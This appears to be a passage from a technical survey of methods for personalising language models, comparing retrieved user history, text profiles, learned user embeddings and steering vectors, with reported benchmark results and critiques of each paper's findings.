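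Wu and colleagues also tested the order of retrieved items. They took the most relevant 10 per cent of each history and put the most relevant items first, last or in the middle. Putting them first gave the best results on ratings and all three writing tasks. The largest difference was on headlines, where ROUGE-1 was 0.161 with these items first and 0.152 with them last. For film tags and citations, the middle was slightly better. Wu and colleagues conclude that items near the start of the prompt have more influence, but truncation could also explain the results. Ten per cent of an average journalist's history is about 29 articles of some 40 words each, which is more than fits in 512 tokens. If the excess was cut from the end of the list, the most relevant items would have been lost when they were placed last.

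A newer test with Qwen3.5-9B suggests that the pairing of inputs and responses matters more. Liu and colleagues measured how much a selected set of history items raised the log-probability of the person's real response, compared with no history. The gain per token was 0.041 with the person's own items, 0.018 when they shuffled that person's responses among the inputs, and 0.024 with correctly paired items from other people, matched for content. Other people's correctly paired items therefore helped slightly more than the person's own shuffled items, which is roughly the reverse of what Wu and colleagues' results would suggest. The figures pool six tasks, including ratings, and have no error ranges, so we can't tell from them on which tasks a larger model uses the pairing. Still, they suggest that the finding from Flan-T5-base may not carry over to current models.

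### Do long context windows make selection unnecessary?

Systems originally used retrieval because users' histories didn't fit in the prompt. That is mostly no longer a problem for a person like the film reviewer, whose 200 reviews come to perhaps 16,000 tokens. But processing all of them at every request still takes compute, and the model may miss the relevant part when it receives everything.

Hayashi and Shin (2026) tested this in *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* with two models, GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 5.5. They used 180 questions from PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark of synthetic conversations averaging about 157,000 characters per user. Each question pairs a request with four candidate replies, only one of which fits a preference the user revealed earlier. Their retriever split the history into sentences, ranked them by embedding similarity to the request, kept the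 highest-ranked ones up to a fixed limit, and restored their original order.

| What the model received | Share of the history | GPT-5.6-terra, % correct | Claude Opus 5.5, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20.0 | 21.7 |
| First half of the history | 50% | 36.1 | 48.3 |
| Retrieved sentences, small budget | 1% | 37.2 | 46.7 |
| Retrieved sentences, larger budget | 5% | 40.6 | 54.4 |
| Whole history | 100% | 43.3 | 54.4 |
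| Only the passage that reveals the preference | 1% | 58.9 | 70.0 |

Using five per cent of the history worked about as well as using all of it. With 180 questions, that comparison is uncertain by around 8 points either way, so it could have missed a moderate difference. In the last row, both models did 15.6 points better with only the right passage than with the whole history, even though the whole history contained that passage. With long context windows, the history no longer has to be cut to fit, but the surrounding text still lowers accuracy.

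The retriever captured none of that possible gain. It found at least one sentence of the relevant passage for only 61 per cent of the questions. Retrieval is difficult because a request rarely repeats the words of the preference it depends on. In Hayashi and Shin's example, a user asks for a morning routine, and the important fact may be in a remark about night shifts.

Both models were 16.7 points less accurate with the retriever than with the full history when the user had stated a preference and later asked the assistant to forget it. Hayashi and Shin suggest that the retriever finds the preference but misses the request to forget it, though they did not test this explanation and had only 30 questions of this type.

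*LUCid* (2026) found an even larger gap on questions that depend on details such as the user's age group, country or medical condition. Accuracy fell from 0.744 with the right evidence to 0.475 with a longer history, barely above the 0.461 with no history. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) tested predictions of whether a message would persuade a particular person. Giving the predictor the latest 10 to 500 raw records worked substantially worse than retrieving some records and turning them into a written profile. The profile method both selects and rewrites records, so the result doesn't show how much the selection contributed.

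In *Beyond Retrieval*, however, a network trained to compress a history into a soft prompt performed best when it received every record. Filtering the history with BM25 beforehand lowered performance on film tags and scholarly titles, whether the filter kept 10, 20, 30 or 50 records. A fixed keyword search can discard records that a trained component would have used. But the network still selects, because it learns how much weight to give each record, and an ordinary chat model reading a long prompt has not been trained to do this.

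### When history makes answers worse

Adding retrieved items usually helps at first and then stops helping. In *PersonaFactor* (2026), Qwen3-8B's scores on LaMP-QA rose quickly with the first few items and then levelled off, with small dips. Retrieval can also improve average quality while making outputs worse for many people or requests. Liu and colleagues found that average quality across six LaMP tasks peaked at five retrieved items, but 23.2 per cent of outputs at that setting were worse than without history. With ten items, the figure was 31.7 per cent.

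In a controlled test, Liu and colleagues found that unhelpful records did more harm when they looked relevant. Adding an irrelevant record to the pool from which their system chose raised the share of harmed outputs only from 11.9 to 13.1 per cent. Adding one that looked relevant but showed conflicting behaviour raised it to 19.0 per cent. For the reviewer, a piece on cookery would do little damage, but a five-star review of another ferry documentary, written as a favour to a friend, could mislead the system badly.

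Conversational assistants may also mention a retrieved fact that is irrelevant to the question. *OP-Bench* (2026) treats this as a separate type of failure and tests for it with questions on topics outside the user's stored preferences. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a user with a stored memory that she enjoyed the food in Paris, who asks a purely historical question and gets an answer that brings up Parisian dining. In *PersistBench* (2026), a request about deep-sea documentaries matches a memory of the user's fear of deep water, almost entirely because both contain the word "deep". These cases are constructed, so they don't show how often real users encounter the failure.

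Retrieved history can also make answers less accurate. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) varied the proportion of a user's history in the prompt and found that accuracy on factual questions fell as the proportion rose, on all three models tested. A system that retrieves history for every request would lose accuracy even on questions that have nothing to do with the user.

As one remedy, Liu and colleagues trained a small controller that adds one record at a time and can stop at any point, including before adding any. It used an average of 512 tokens of history, compared with 918 for the fixed set of five records. The share of outputs that were worse than with no history fell from 23.2 to 15.0 per cent.

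## How is a text profile made, and what does it leave out?

A text profile can draw on all 200 of the reviewer's old pieces, while a search for the ferry film finds only a few. The simplest way to make a profile is to give a language model the history and ask for a summary, which is how Sorensen and colleagues produced their value profiles. The system can store the summary in advance, so it adds little delay to an answer.

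Richardson, Kar and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models*, using the six public tasks from an early version of LaMP that had news categories in place of film tags. They wrote a different instruction for each task. For citations, the model had to describe a researcher's interests. For headlines, it had to describe the journalist's usual template precisely enough to predict the next headline. The product-rating profile had only two blanks, one for the customer's most common score in positive reviews and one for the most common score in negative reviews.

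GPT-3.5 or Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, wrote the summaries, and a fine-tuned Flan-T5-base did the tasks. Flan-T5-base has a 512-token limit, so adding a summary left room for one retrieved item instead of four. The table uses GPT-3.5's summaries, except in the news-category and rating tasks, for which only Vicuna wrote summaries.

| Task (metric) | No history | One item | Four items | Summary alone | Summary and one item |
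|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation (accuracy) | 0.516 | 0.650 | 0.709 | 0.738 | 0.743 |
| News category (accuracy) | 0.731 | 0.782 | 0.807 | 0.801 | 0.814 |
| Product rating (MAE, lower is better) | 0.311 | 0.284 | 0.280 | 0.305 | 0.277 |
| News headline (ROUGE-1) | 0.152 | 0.177 | 0.188 | 0.170 | 0.181 |
| Scholarly title (ROUGE-1) | 0.424 | 0.447 | 0.448 | 0.424 | 0.448 |
| Tweet (ROUGE-1) | 0.510 | 0.502 | 0.513 | 0.510 | 0.512 |

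Summaries helped most when the task depended on the subjects a person writes about. The model predicted a researcher's citations better from a paragraph about her interests than from four of her papers. The summary alone did no better than no history on scholarly titles and tweets, where it was supposed to describe how the person writes. Flan-T5-base, a small model from 2022, may have been unable to follow a description of style, so this result is weak evidence about what current models could do with one.

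The quality of the summary also depended on the model that wrote it. In one example from Richardson and colleagues, Vicuna summarized a researcher as a list of eleven items that look like paper titles, and Flan-T5-base chose the wrong citation when given that list. It chose the right one when given GPT-3.5's summary, which described the same researcher's interests in prose.

### Training without a reference profile

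Developers usually train a model to summarise by showing it good summaries, but they have none for user histories because no single summary of a person is the correct one. They can instead have a second language model read the history and the profile, then score the profile from 1 to 10 for coherence, accuracy and coverage, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025) object in *RLPF* that such scores are subjective because nobody has agreed on the criteria. A profile could also read well but be useless for prediction.

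Their alternative, reinforcement learning from prediction feedback, rewards a profile when it leads to correct predictions about the user. Suppose the system hides the film the reviewer watched after her first 50. A small model, Gemini 1.0 Nano-2, summarises the 50 titles and ratings. A larger model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, is given only the summary and picks the hidden film from four options. The reward is 1 if the pick is right and 0 if it is wrong, plus a small bonus for brevity. Training makes summaries with higher rewards more probable. It also penalises the small model for moving far from its original behaviour, since it might otherwise learn to write summaries that only the larger model could use.

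This raised accuracy on the hidden item from 0.607 to 0.719 for films, from 0.664 to 0.709 for books and from 0.483 to 0.560 for places reviewed on Google. The trained summaries averaged 200 tokens, compared with 748 for the raw lists. They still gave higher accuracy than the raw lists for books and places, and were slightly less accurate for films (0.719 compared with 0.733). The models are from 2023, and newer ones may make better use of a raw list.

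In *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2024) replaced the model that answers questions with an embedding model that ranks products. Their method, LangPTune, writes two profiles of the same customer, ranks the whole catalogue by similarity to each, and makes the profile with the better ranking more probable. It alternates this step with training the embedding model. NDCG, the measure of ranking quality, is 1 if the product the customer went on to choose comes first, about 0.63 if it comes second, and progressively lower further down the list, with a value of zero beyond a cut-off.

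Better profiles accounted for only part of the gain. On Amazon films, full training raised NDCG from 0.023 to 0.049, but training the embedding model alone raised it to 0.046. On books, though, training only the profile writer helped more than training only the embedding model.

Gao and colleagues also measured how much recommendation quality drops when a user's history is first turned into a text profile. NDCG on films was 0.032 with profiles of at most 64 tokens, and rose to 0.044 at 128, 0.048 at 256 and 0.049 at 512. An embedding model trained directly on the product descriptions scored 0.054. The best profiles therefore scored about 9 per cent lower, and a longer limit would probably not have recovered much of the difference. The loss is more striking because each history had only four products, and a 512-token profile has ample room to name four films.

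### How BLUE trains a profiler

Tan and colleagues use both kinds of reward in their method, BLUE. The profiler is Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, a very small model. It receives a list of products with the user's star ratings and is instructed to summarise, within 200 words, the preferences that would help predict the next purchase. During training it writes eight profiles for each user.

The first reward comes from an embedding model that stays frozen. It turns the profile into a vector, and does the same for the item the user chose next and for 128 other items. If s⁺ is the similarity between the profile and the real next item, the score is

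log [ exp(s⁺ / 0.07) / Σ exp(s / 0.07) ]

where the sum runs over the real item and the 128 others. The score is always below zero and gets closer to zero as the real item stands out from the rest. Dividing by 0.07 makes small differences count: an item whose similarity is 0.07 higher gets about 2.7 times the weight.

BLUE averages this score with its reverse, which is high when the item is closer to this user's profile than to the profiles of other users in the same training batch. A generic profile such as "Enjoys engaging films" should do badly on the second score, because it is about as close to everyone else's next film as to the reviewer's. BLUE computes the average once for the profile alone and once for the profile together with the user's ten latest items, then adds the two averages.

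For the second reward, the profiler answers a multiple-choice question about the next item using its own profile, without the history. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The training procedure is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the profiles of one user with each other. If R₁ to R₈ are the total rewards of the eight profiles, the advantage of profile i is

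Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R₁…R₈) / standard deviation of R₁…R₈

Training makes profiles with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only four profiles of the reviewer, with rewards of −4, −3, −3 and −2. The mean is −3 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The procedure only needs a way to tell which profiles of the same person worked better, so nobody has to supply a correct one. It also limits how far one update can move the model and, as in RLPF, penalises drift from the original model.

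Tan and colleagues trained BLUE on clothing purchases and also tested it on other products and Google reviews. They then removed parts of the reward, always giving the system the profile and the ten latest items. Without the embedding reward, NDCG for ranking 100 candidates fell from 0.173 to 0.136 on clothing and from 0.329 to 0.252 on books. Most of the benefit came from comparing the real item with other items, since removing only that comparison hurt the ranking as much as removing the whole embedding reward.

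Removing the multiple-choice reward left the rankings almost unchanged. But when a language model used the profiles to answer questions, its accuracy on the next item fell from 0.557 to 0.510 on clothing and from 0.669 to 0.633 on books. The embedding reward therefore helped with both uses of a profile, while the multiple-choice reward helped mainly when a language model used the profile to answer questions.

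### Tastes without a rating scale

The question-answering test shows most clearly what these profiles lose. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model received a profile, a history or both, and answered two questions about each user: which of four items came next, and how many stars the user gave it. Random guessing would get the first question right 25 per cent of the time. For the second, the model saw the product's description but not the user's review, so the errors are much larger than on LaMP's rating task, where the input includes the review.

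| Data | Measure | BLUE profile alone | Full history | Ten latest items | Ten latest items and BLUE profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Next item (accuracy) | 0.432 | 0.438 | 0.430 | 0.557 |
| | Rating (MAE) | 1.598 | 1.047 | 1.263 | 1.020 |
| Books | Next item | 0.582 | 0.592 | 0.595 | 0.669 |
| | Rating | 1.535 | 0.864 | 1.026 | 0.867 |
| Electronics | Next item | 0.425 | 0.515 | 0.423 | 0.545 |
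| | Rating | 1.656 | 1.102 | 1.238 | 1.093 |
| Sports | Next item | 0.452 | 0.556 | 0.460 | 0.592 |
| | Rating | 1.491 | 1.040 | 1.210 | 0.876 |
| Google reviews | Next item | 0.351 | 0.221 | 0.283 | 0.510 |
| | Rating | 1.823 | 0.835 | 1.075 | 1.109 |

On clothing and books, the profile predicted the next item about as well as the full history did. Each test set has between 1,200 and 1,350 users, so differences of about a point mean little. The profile did clearly worse on electronics (by 9 points) and sports (by 10 points). In discussing a separate ranking test, Tan and colleagues suggest that choices of electronics depend on details such as brand, model and compatibility, which a summary of preferences tends to drop.

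The profile's large lead over the full history on Google reviews overstates how useful the profile is, because the full history did worse than random guessing there. The model evidently couldn't use a list of about 75 places to predict the next one. Combining the profile with the ten latest items gave the best next-item predictions on all five datasets.

Rating predictions, however, were less accurate with the profile alone than with the full history on every dataset. The error was larger by about half a star on clothing and sports and by a whole star on Google reviews. The Google error of 1.823 is not much better than that of a random guess from one to five stars, which is off by 2 on average if the true rating is five and by 1.4 if it is four. Tan and colleagues report no result for a model with no information about the user, so the profile may have added nothing to the Google predictions.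 They write that BLUE had the lowest rating error of the profile methods on books and sports, but their table shows a competing method with a slightly lower error on each.

The most likely explanation, though this is an inference, is that the profile records a person's tastes but not how strictly they rate items. The history includes a star rating for every item, but the profiler's instruction concerns only what the user will buy next, and neither reward depends on the ratings. The Google results fit this explanation well, because the same history that was useless for predicting the next place gave the lowest rating error in the table.

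In one of the paper's examples, the profile loses this information as training proceeds. A Google user rated 40 places and gave 39 of them five stars. After 200 training steps, the profile mentioned the five-star ratings but wrongly described them as a liking for highly rated places. After 800 steps, it did not mention ratings at all. Anyone who had seen the list would guess five stars for the next place and would probably be right.

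If the film reviewer and a more generous critic both love long documentaries and dislike spectacle, a profiler trained like BLUE could write the same 200 words about each. A model reading them would correctly predict that both would choose the ferry film, but it might also predict five stars from both, though the reviewer gives three or four to films she likes. Adding her latest ten reviews would have corrected the mistake. In the test, adding the ten latest items to the profile cut the rating error on clothing from 1.598 to 1.020.

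Once those items had supplied the rating scale, adding the profile still reduced the error on all four kinds of Amazon product, presumably because a person's tastes help predict whether she will like a product. For Google reviews, Tan and colleagues report two different errors for the ten latest items alone, 1.075 in one table and 1.275 in another, so it is unclear whether the profile helped there.

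Prose can express what these profiles leave out. For example, "usually three or four stars, five almost never" describes a user's ratings in eight words, and Richardson and colleagues got something close to it by asking for the two most common scores. Training can also encourage summaries to include such information. When Wu, Ning and colleagues rewarded summaries for predicting the next film, accuracy on ratings rose by 3.1 per cent over the untrained summaries. When they rewarded summaries for predicting ratings, it rose by 8.0 per cent, but accuracy on the next film fell by 2.8 per cent. A profile trained for one prediction may therefore be a poor choice for another.

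### Interests that drop out

Many generated profiles are too general to distinguish one person from another. Wu, Ning and colleagues print an Amazon customer's history of 50 books and the summary their trained model wrote. According to the summary, the customer likes historical fiction, mysteries and thrillers that are "well-written and engaging", which is accurate but would also be true of many other readers.

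At least six of the 50 books are about European settlers in colonial Kenya, among them *Out of Africa*, *White Mischief* and biographies of Isak Dinesen and Beryl Markham. A bookseller would notice this at once, but the trained summary, the untrained summary and the one trained with RLAIF all leave it out.

BLUE's Google example has a similar gap. The user visited several beaches and two fishing-tackle shops, one of them far upstate. None of the five profiles printed from different stages of training mentions fishing.

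Rewarding profiles for helping to predict the next item probably encourages these omissions. If 6 of the reviewer's 200 films were silent comedies and her habits stayed the same, there would be about a 3 per cent chance that her next film was one. A sentence about silent comedies would rarely earn a reward, and it would take up space in a 200-word profile. But if she asked for something unusual to watch on her birthday, that sentence might be the most useful one in the profile. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may under-represent subtle traits that don't help with its training objectives.

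### Invented traits and old profiles

Profiles also contain claims that the history doesn't support. Wu, Ning and colleagues found that untrained summaries sometimes mentioned popular films, such as *The Godfather*, that the user had never watched. Training reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them, and it introduced stock phrases across users, such as "I am always up for a good recommendation". A larger Gemini model compared the summaries with the histories and chose the trained ones as more factually accurate in 61 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the data. On books, however, it chose the RLAIF summaries about 60 per cent of the time.

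Some of BLUE's mistakes come from not knowing what a name refers to. At one stage, the profile of the Google user treated a Subway restaurant in Rome, New York, as a sign of liking good public transport. An earlier version inferred an interest in baseball from Roosevelt Field, which is a shopping centre. The final version still listed a church and a branch of The Home Depot as evidence of a love of beaches and parks. A larger profiler would probably avoid most of these mistakes.

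Profiles written by larger models have done better in checks. *Know You First and Be You Better* (2025) had two annotators compare profiles by GPT-4o with the conversations they came from. They rated the profiles an average of 4.64 out of 5 for objective facts and 4.19 for descriptions of character, so the model was less reliable where it had to interpret. For *Wiki-Talkie* (2026), one author checked 50 profiles in five languages against the user pages they were based on. All 50 contained relevant and supported information, and the errors were isolated factual slips. User pages are probably easier to summarise than lists of purchases, because people often describe themselves there. Checking for unsupported statements also wouldn't detect omissions, such as the one in the summary that left out Kenya.

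Stereotyping is harder to detect because a guess based on a person's group can be right. BLUE's final Google profile describes the user as liking "American-style food", although the history includes Mamajuana Cafe and Las Americas Bakery. The model may default to this description, but one example isn't enough to tell. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) examine this question for music in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*.

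*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes a test that could separate lucky guesses from supported claims. An assistant receives a few facts about a user and a request that encourages it to go beyond them, such as describing the user's home or what stresses them most. A model judge then extracts every claim about the user and classifies it using both the facts the assistant had and the user's true attributes.

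A profile prompt can also include a heading for what the user's history leaves unclear. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a model reads 50 exchanges by one user of a role-playing app and writes a profile under six headings. The last heading is for anything the examples don't show or show inconsistently. For the reviewer, the model might write there that her history doesn't show how she likes an assistant to write to her, which is better than guessing from her dry reviews.

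Finally, a stored profile goes out of date as the person changes. The tests of RLPF, LangPTune and BLUE don't show how fast this happens, because each used the item that came directly after the history, when the profile was still current. Tan and colleagues measured how much more the next item resembled the user's ten latest items than the whole history. The difference in similarity was 0.083 for electronics, about 0.03 for clothing, books and sports, and 0.002 for Google reviews. An old profile would therefore probably do the most harm for electronics, where someone who bought camera parts in spring may be shopping for a router by autumn.

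## How does a learned embedding represent a user?

Training adjusts the numbers in a learned embedding directly to improve the language model's predictions of the person's responses. The embedding therefore isn't limited to what a writer managed to put into words, as a text profile is.

Some systems keep a table with one row of numbers for each known user. A row starts with arbitrary values, and training changes it whenever the model predicts that user's responses badly. Training on the film reviewer's 200 reviews would leave her row with whatever numbers best helped the model predict them. A new user has no row until the system collects examples from that person and trains on them.

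Other systems use an encoder, a network that reads a person's history and computes a vector from it. The same encoder weights are used for everyone, so it works for people who weren't in its training data, and when the reviewer publishes another piece, the system can update her vector by running the encoder again. However, an encoder can only represent differences between people that it learned to detect in training. If the reviewer's rule about padding is unusual, an encoder trained on other critics may give her almost the same vector as someone who likes every slow film.

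### Getting the vector into the language model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has its own vector, called a hidden state. Attention compares a token's hidden state with those of other tokens and takes a weighted average of what they contain. A soft prompt uses the model's existing attention, so the text's tokens attend to the user's vectors as if they were words. These vectors must therefore be the same width as the model's word vectors.

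Cross-attention keeps the user's vectors separate from the input text and adds a step in which the hidden states attend to them. The vectors can then have fewer dimensions than token embeddings, and the model can use them at several layers, but the added step requires new weights.

*User-LLM* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared cross-attention with a soft prompt using PaLM-2 XXS, a small Google model. The encoder's input is ID numbers rather than prose, representing things such as a film's name, genre and rating. It turns each event into one vector and is trained to predict the next event in tens of thousands of histories. The encoder and the language model are then trained together on questions about the user. Cross-attention did better than the soft prompt on most tasks. For writing reviews of places on Google, it had a ROUGE score of 11.7 out of 100, compared with 9.1 for the soft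 prompt. The soft prompt was slightly better at naming an Amazon customer's favourite category, with 89.4 per cent accuracy compared with 89.0.

Much of the appeal was that shorter inputs require less computation. A history of 200 films took 2,500 tokens as text, whereas User-LLM kept the language model's input at 32 tokens for any length of history. Ning and colleagues cite a similar 2024 system by Doddapaneni and colleagues that computed vectors from written records of activity and used them as a soft prompt. These systems used small models and mostly predicted what people would watch or buy.

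### Persona-Plug

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs + Persona-Plug = Personalized LLMs*, applied the idea to LaMP's tasks and a larger model, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XXL. Their method, Persona-Plug, turns each past item into a vector hᵢ with a small text encoder that stays frozen. A second copy of that encoder, which does train, turns the present input into a vector x. The system then weights and pools the history:

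wᵢ = exp(x · hᵢ) / Σ exp(x · hⱼ)

P = Σ wᵢ · Proj(hᵢ)

Proj is a small network that converts each item's vector to the language model's format. If the ferry film's dot products with three old reviews are 2, 1 and 0, the reviews' weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A retriever limited to one review would drop the other two, which here contribute a third of the result. The language model stays unchanged and receives the single vector P in front of its input, together with an "instruction" vector that is the same for every user of a task.

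The table gives results on LaMP's test sets for returning users. The selected-retriever column comes from the selection model of Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani described earlier.

| Task (metric) | No history | Contriever | Selected retriever | Persona-Plug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation (accuracy) | 0.502 | 0.636 | 0.672 | 0.700 |
| Film tag (accuracy) | 0.359 | 0.396 | 0.430 | 0.559 |
| Product rating (MAE, lower is better) | 0.308 | 0.299 | 0.264 | 0.242 |
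| News headline (ROUGE-1) | 0.176 | 0.183 | 0.203 | 0.211 |
| Scholarly title (ROUGE-1) | 0.478 | 0.483 | 0.480 | 0.487 |
| Tweet (ROUGE-1) | 0.449 | 0.440 | 0.461 | 0.537 |

Persona-Plug came first on every task, but some of its lead may come from training on the tasks rather than from information about the user. The language model in the retrieval columns had no training on these tasks, while the trainable parts of Persona-Plug learned from 5,000 to 20,000 examples of each. On tweets, where retrieved history barely helped, those parts may mainly have adapted the model to the general style of tweets in this collection. Scores fell only slightly when Liu, Zhu and colleagues removed the instruction vector, but Proj could encode the same general information. Testing with another user's history, as LaMP-QA does, would separate the two explanations, but they report no such test.

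The weighting made very little difference. Replacing it with a plain average of the history changed film-tag accuracy on the validation set from 0.565 to 0.564 and slightly raised the tweet score. A plain average is more practical because it doesn't depend on the request, so the system could compute one vector for the reviewer and store only that. With weighting, the system must keep every item's vector and pool them again for each request.

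### TAP-PER: a stored prefix and a computed one

TAP-PER, the method in *Beyond Retrieval*, combines a table with an encoder. It first trains Llama-3.1-8B on each task with all users' data, then freezes the result so that later steps can focus on differences between users.

Each user's row in a table holds a soft prompt of eight vectors with 4,096 numbers each. This prefix, P_u, is the same for every request from that user.

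A second prefix depends on the request. The system represents each past record by the average of its tokens' embeddings, taken from the language model's input layer, and represents the request in the same way. Averaging discards word order, so "slow but never padded" and "padded but never slow" come out almost identical. A small network gives record j a relevance score sⱼ based on the two vectors, their difference and their element-by-element product. TAP-PER then lowers the scores of older records:

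s̃ⱼ = sⱼ − λₜ log(1 + Δtⱼ) − λₒ log(1 + Δπⱼ)

Δtⱼ is the time between the record and the request, Δπⱼ is how many places back the record is in the history, and λₜ and λₒ are learned during training. The adjusted scores become weights through the same exponential formula as in Persona-Plug, so the time term multiplies a record's weight by (1 + Δtⱼ) to the power −λₜ. If λₜ were 0.5, a record 3 time units old would get half the weight of a new one with the same relevance score, and a record 99 units old would get a tenth. The weight falls more slowly as a record ages, so an old review of a lighthouse film could still get the most weight if it were relevant enough.

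The system averages the records' vectors with these weights, and another small network turns the average into eight vectors, P_q. The final soft prompt is P_u + P_q. More elaborate ways of combining the two, such as a learned gate, gave no consistent benefit.

The last part is the bridge, a small LoRA trained along with the prefixes. It adjusts the model's attention weights so that the model makes better use of the prefixes. All users share one bridge, so it isn't a per-user adapter.

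*Beyond Retrieval* tested the method with one part removed at a time. Scores are accuracy except for ratings, which use MAE (lower is better), and the two writing tasks, which use ROUGE-1.

| Task | Test questions | Task training only | Full TAP-PER | No stored prefix | No request prefix | No bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | 123 | 0.642 | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0.659 |
| News category | 6,033 | 0.789 | 0.838 | 0.808 | 0.837 | 0.814 |
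| Film tag | 3,302 | 0.595 | 0.751 | 0.657 | 0.733 | 0.702 |
| Product rating | 112 | 0.286 | 0.170 | 0.188 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| News headline | 6,275 | 0.202 | 0.219 | 0.212 | 0.218 | 0.211 |
| Scholarly title | 107 | 0.512 | 0.538 | 0.507 | 0.523 | 0.508 |

On film tags, removing the stored prefix lowered performance by 9.4 points and removing the bridge lowered it by 4.9. Removing the bridge hurt more than removing any other component on citations and headlines, but not on film tags or news categories, although the paper's description of the method says that it hurts most. On the three tasks with thousands of test questions, the stored prefix and the bridge contributed the most, and the request prefix added little except on film tags.

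For ratings, by contrast, the request prefix mattered more than the stored one, perhaps because a past review that resembles the new one is a good guide to its stars. But the test set had only 112 reviews, and the difference between 0.170 and 0.188 amounts to two stars in total. The evidence for the time terms is stronger, since film-tag accuracy fell from 0.751 to 0.714 without them.

The stored prefix for one person contains 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers. At two bytes each, that is 64 kilobytes, slightly less than the reviewer's 200 reviews take up as plain text. The request prefix also needs a vector for every past record, which adds 200 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 1.6 megabytes. The part trained for each person is therefore small, but the total data needed for each person is much larger than the review text. The attention and projection networks and the bridge add about 205 million shared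 weights.

For a new user, TAP-PER sets the stored prefix to zero and relies on the request prefix. Among users who were left out of the second stage of training, this raised film-tag accuracy from 0.607 to 0.627 and the title score from 0.528 to 0.575. These users still had histories; without any history, TAP-PER gives everyone the same answers. *Beyond Retrieval* also warns that training a stored prefix on only one or two examples can be unstable. The main results come from 49 to 101 of the most active users in each task, so they provide little evidence of how well a stored prefix works for an ordinary user.

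### Steering vectors

A steering vector changes the model's hidden states instead of its input. The system adds the same vector at a chosen layer while the model writes, which pushes the text in one direction, such as towards a more formal tone. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made one vector for each user, which they called a StyleVector, in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*.

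For each past input xᵢ, GPT-3.5 writes a generic response ŷᵢ to set beside the person's own response yᵢ. The system feeds both versions through the personalised model, Llama-2-7B-chat, and records the hidden state h of the last token at the chosen layer. The user's vector is the average difference:

s = (1/n) · Σ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)]

As the model writes, each hidden state h becomes h + αs, where α sets how strongly s is applied. In principle, the subject matter cancels out because both texts respond to the same input. The reviewer's vector might then capture her dryness and short sentences.

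Nothing needs training, and the vector takes up about 0.01 megabytes, compared with 17 megabytes for a LoRA adapter in the same experiment. ROUGE-L rose from 0.109 to 0.137 on scholarly titles and from 0.251 to 0.283 on tweets, but barely changed on headlines (0.040 to 0.041) and abstracts. In one example, the vector came from a journalist who likes headlines with a colon and "Tips for". The steered model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents", while the unsteered one wrote "Set boundaries and rules for internet use".

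Zhang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could separate people's own texts from the generic ones at every layer, which they take as evidence that the model encodes personal style. But GPT-3.5 wrote all the generic texts, so the classifier may have learned to tell human writing from machine writing. For the same reason, part of the vector probably points from "machine" to "human" for every user. This could account for much of the improvement on titles, where the unsteered chat model scored far below the 0.43 that Flan-T5-XXL reaches without history. Steering the model with another user's vector would help test this.

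Later methods try to remove content from the vector that isn't specific to the user. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *SteerX* that an average over everything a person wrote includes stock phrases that reveal nothing about her. They measure how much more probable each word of a past text becomes when the model can see the rest of her history. They keep the words with the largest increase, have a model turn them into fluent sentences, and compute the steering vector from those sentences. They report that this improved two existing steering methods.

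*From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents GLASS, a method that uses a sparse autoencoder. This type of network converts a hidden state into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from the list. GLASS averages these features over all of a user's past text and converts the average back into a steering vector. It adds a second vector for the type of request, because the same person may write differently in a formal email and a forum post. With Llama-3-8B, ROUGE-1 on headlines was 0.155 without personalisation, 0.173 with StyleVector and 0.187 with GLASS. GLASS scored 0.177 without the vector for the type of request.

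The autoencoder may not isolate style, although Chen and colleagues argue that it does. The step that rebuilds hidden states is linear, so GLASS's general vector equals the average of the rebuilt hidden states. If the rebuilding were accurate, this vector would be nearly the same as a plain average of the user's hidden states, which did much worse in their tests. The improvement must therefore come from what the autoencoder fails to rebuild, or from other choices such as the layer. GPT-5, acting as judge, also gave GLASS's headlines an average of only 2.09 for personalisation on a scale from 1 to 5. This was the highest score of any method on headlines, compared with 1.12 for the unpersonalised model.

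### What vectors keep and lose

Vectors seem good at recording what a person usually does. In User-LLM's test on Google reviews, the model correctly named the most frequent category of place in a user's history 86.2 per cent of the time with vectors and 74.1 per cent with the history as text. Vectors did slightly worse at predicting the exact next place, which was among the model's top five guesses in 5.2 per cent of cases with vectors and 5.7 per cent with text. But they did better than text at predicting the next film or Amazon product.

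Persona-Plug's results also support this. When it pooled only the four most relevant items instead of the whole history, film-tag accuracy fell from 0.565 to 0.492, probably because four items can't show how often someone uses each tag. Adding the text of one retrieved item to the prompt improved results on the other five tasks and cut the rating error from 0.231 to 0.215. Liu, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the vector captures general habits while the retrieved item supplies detail.

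A user's embedding also reflects patterns the encoder learned from other people. If people who like slow documentaries also tend to like a certain director, the reviewer's vector can reflect that before she has seen any of his films. User-LLM's top prediction for the next film was right 5.5 per cent of the time with an encoder pretrained on users' histories, and 4.3 per cent with one that started from random weights.

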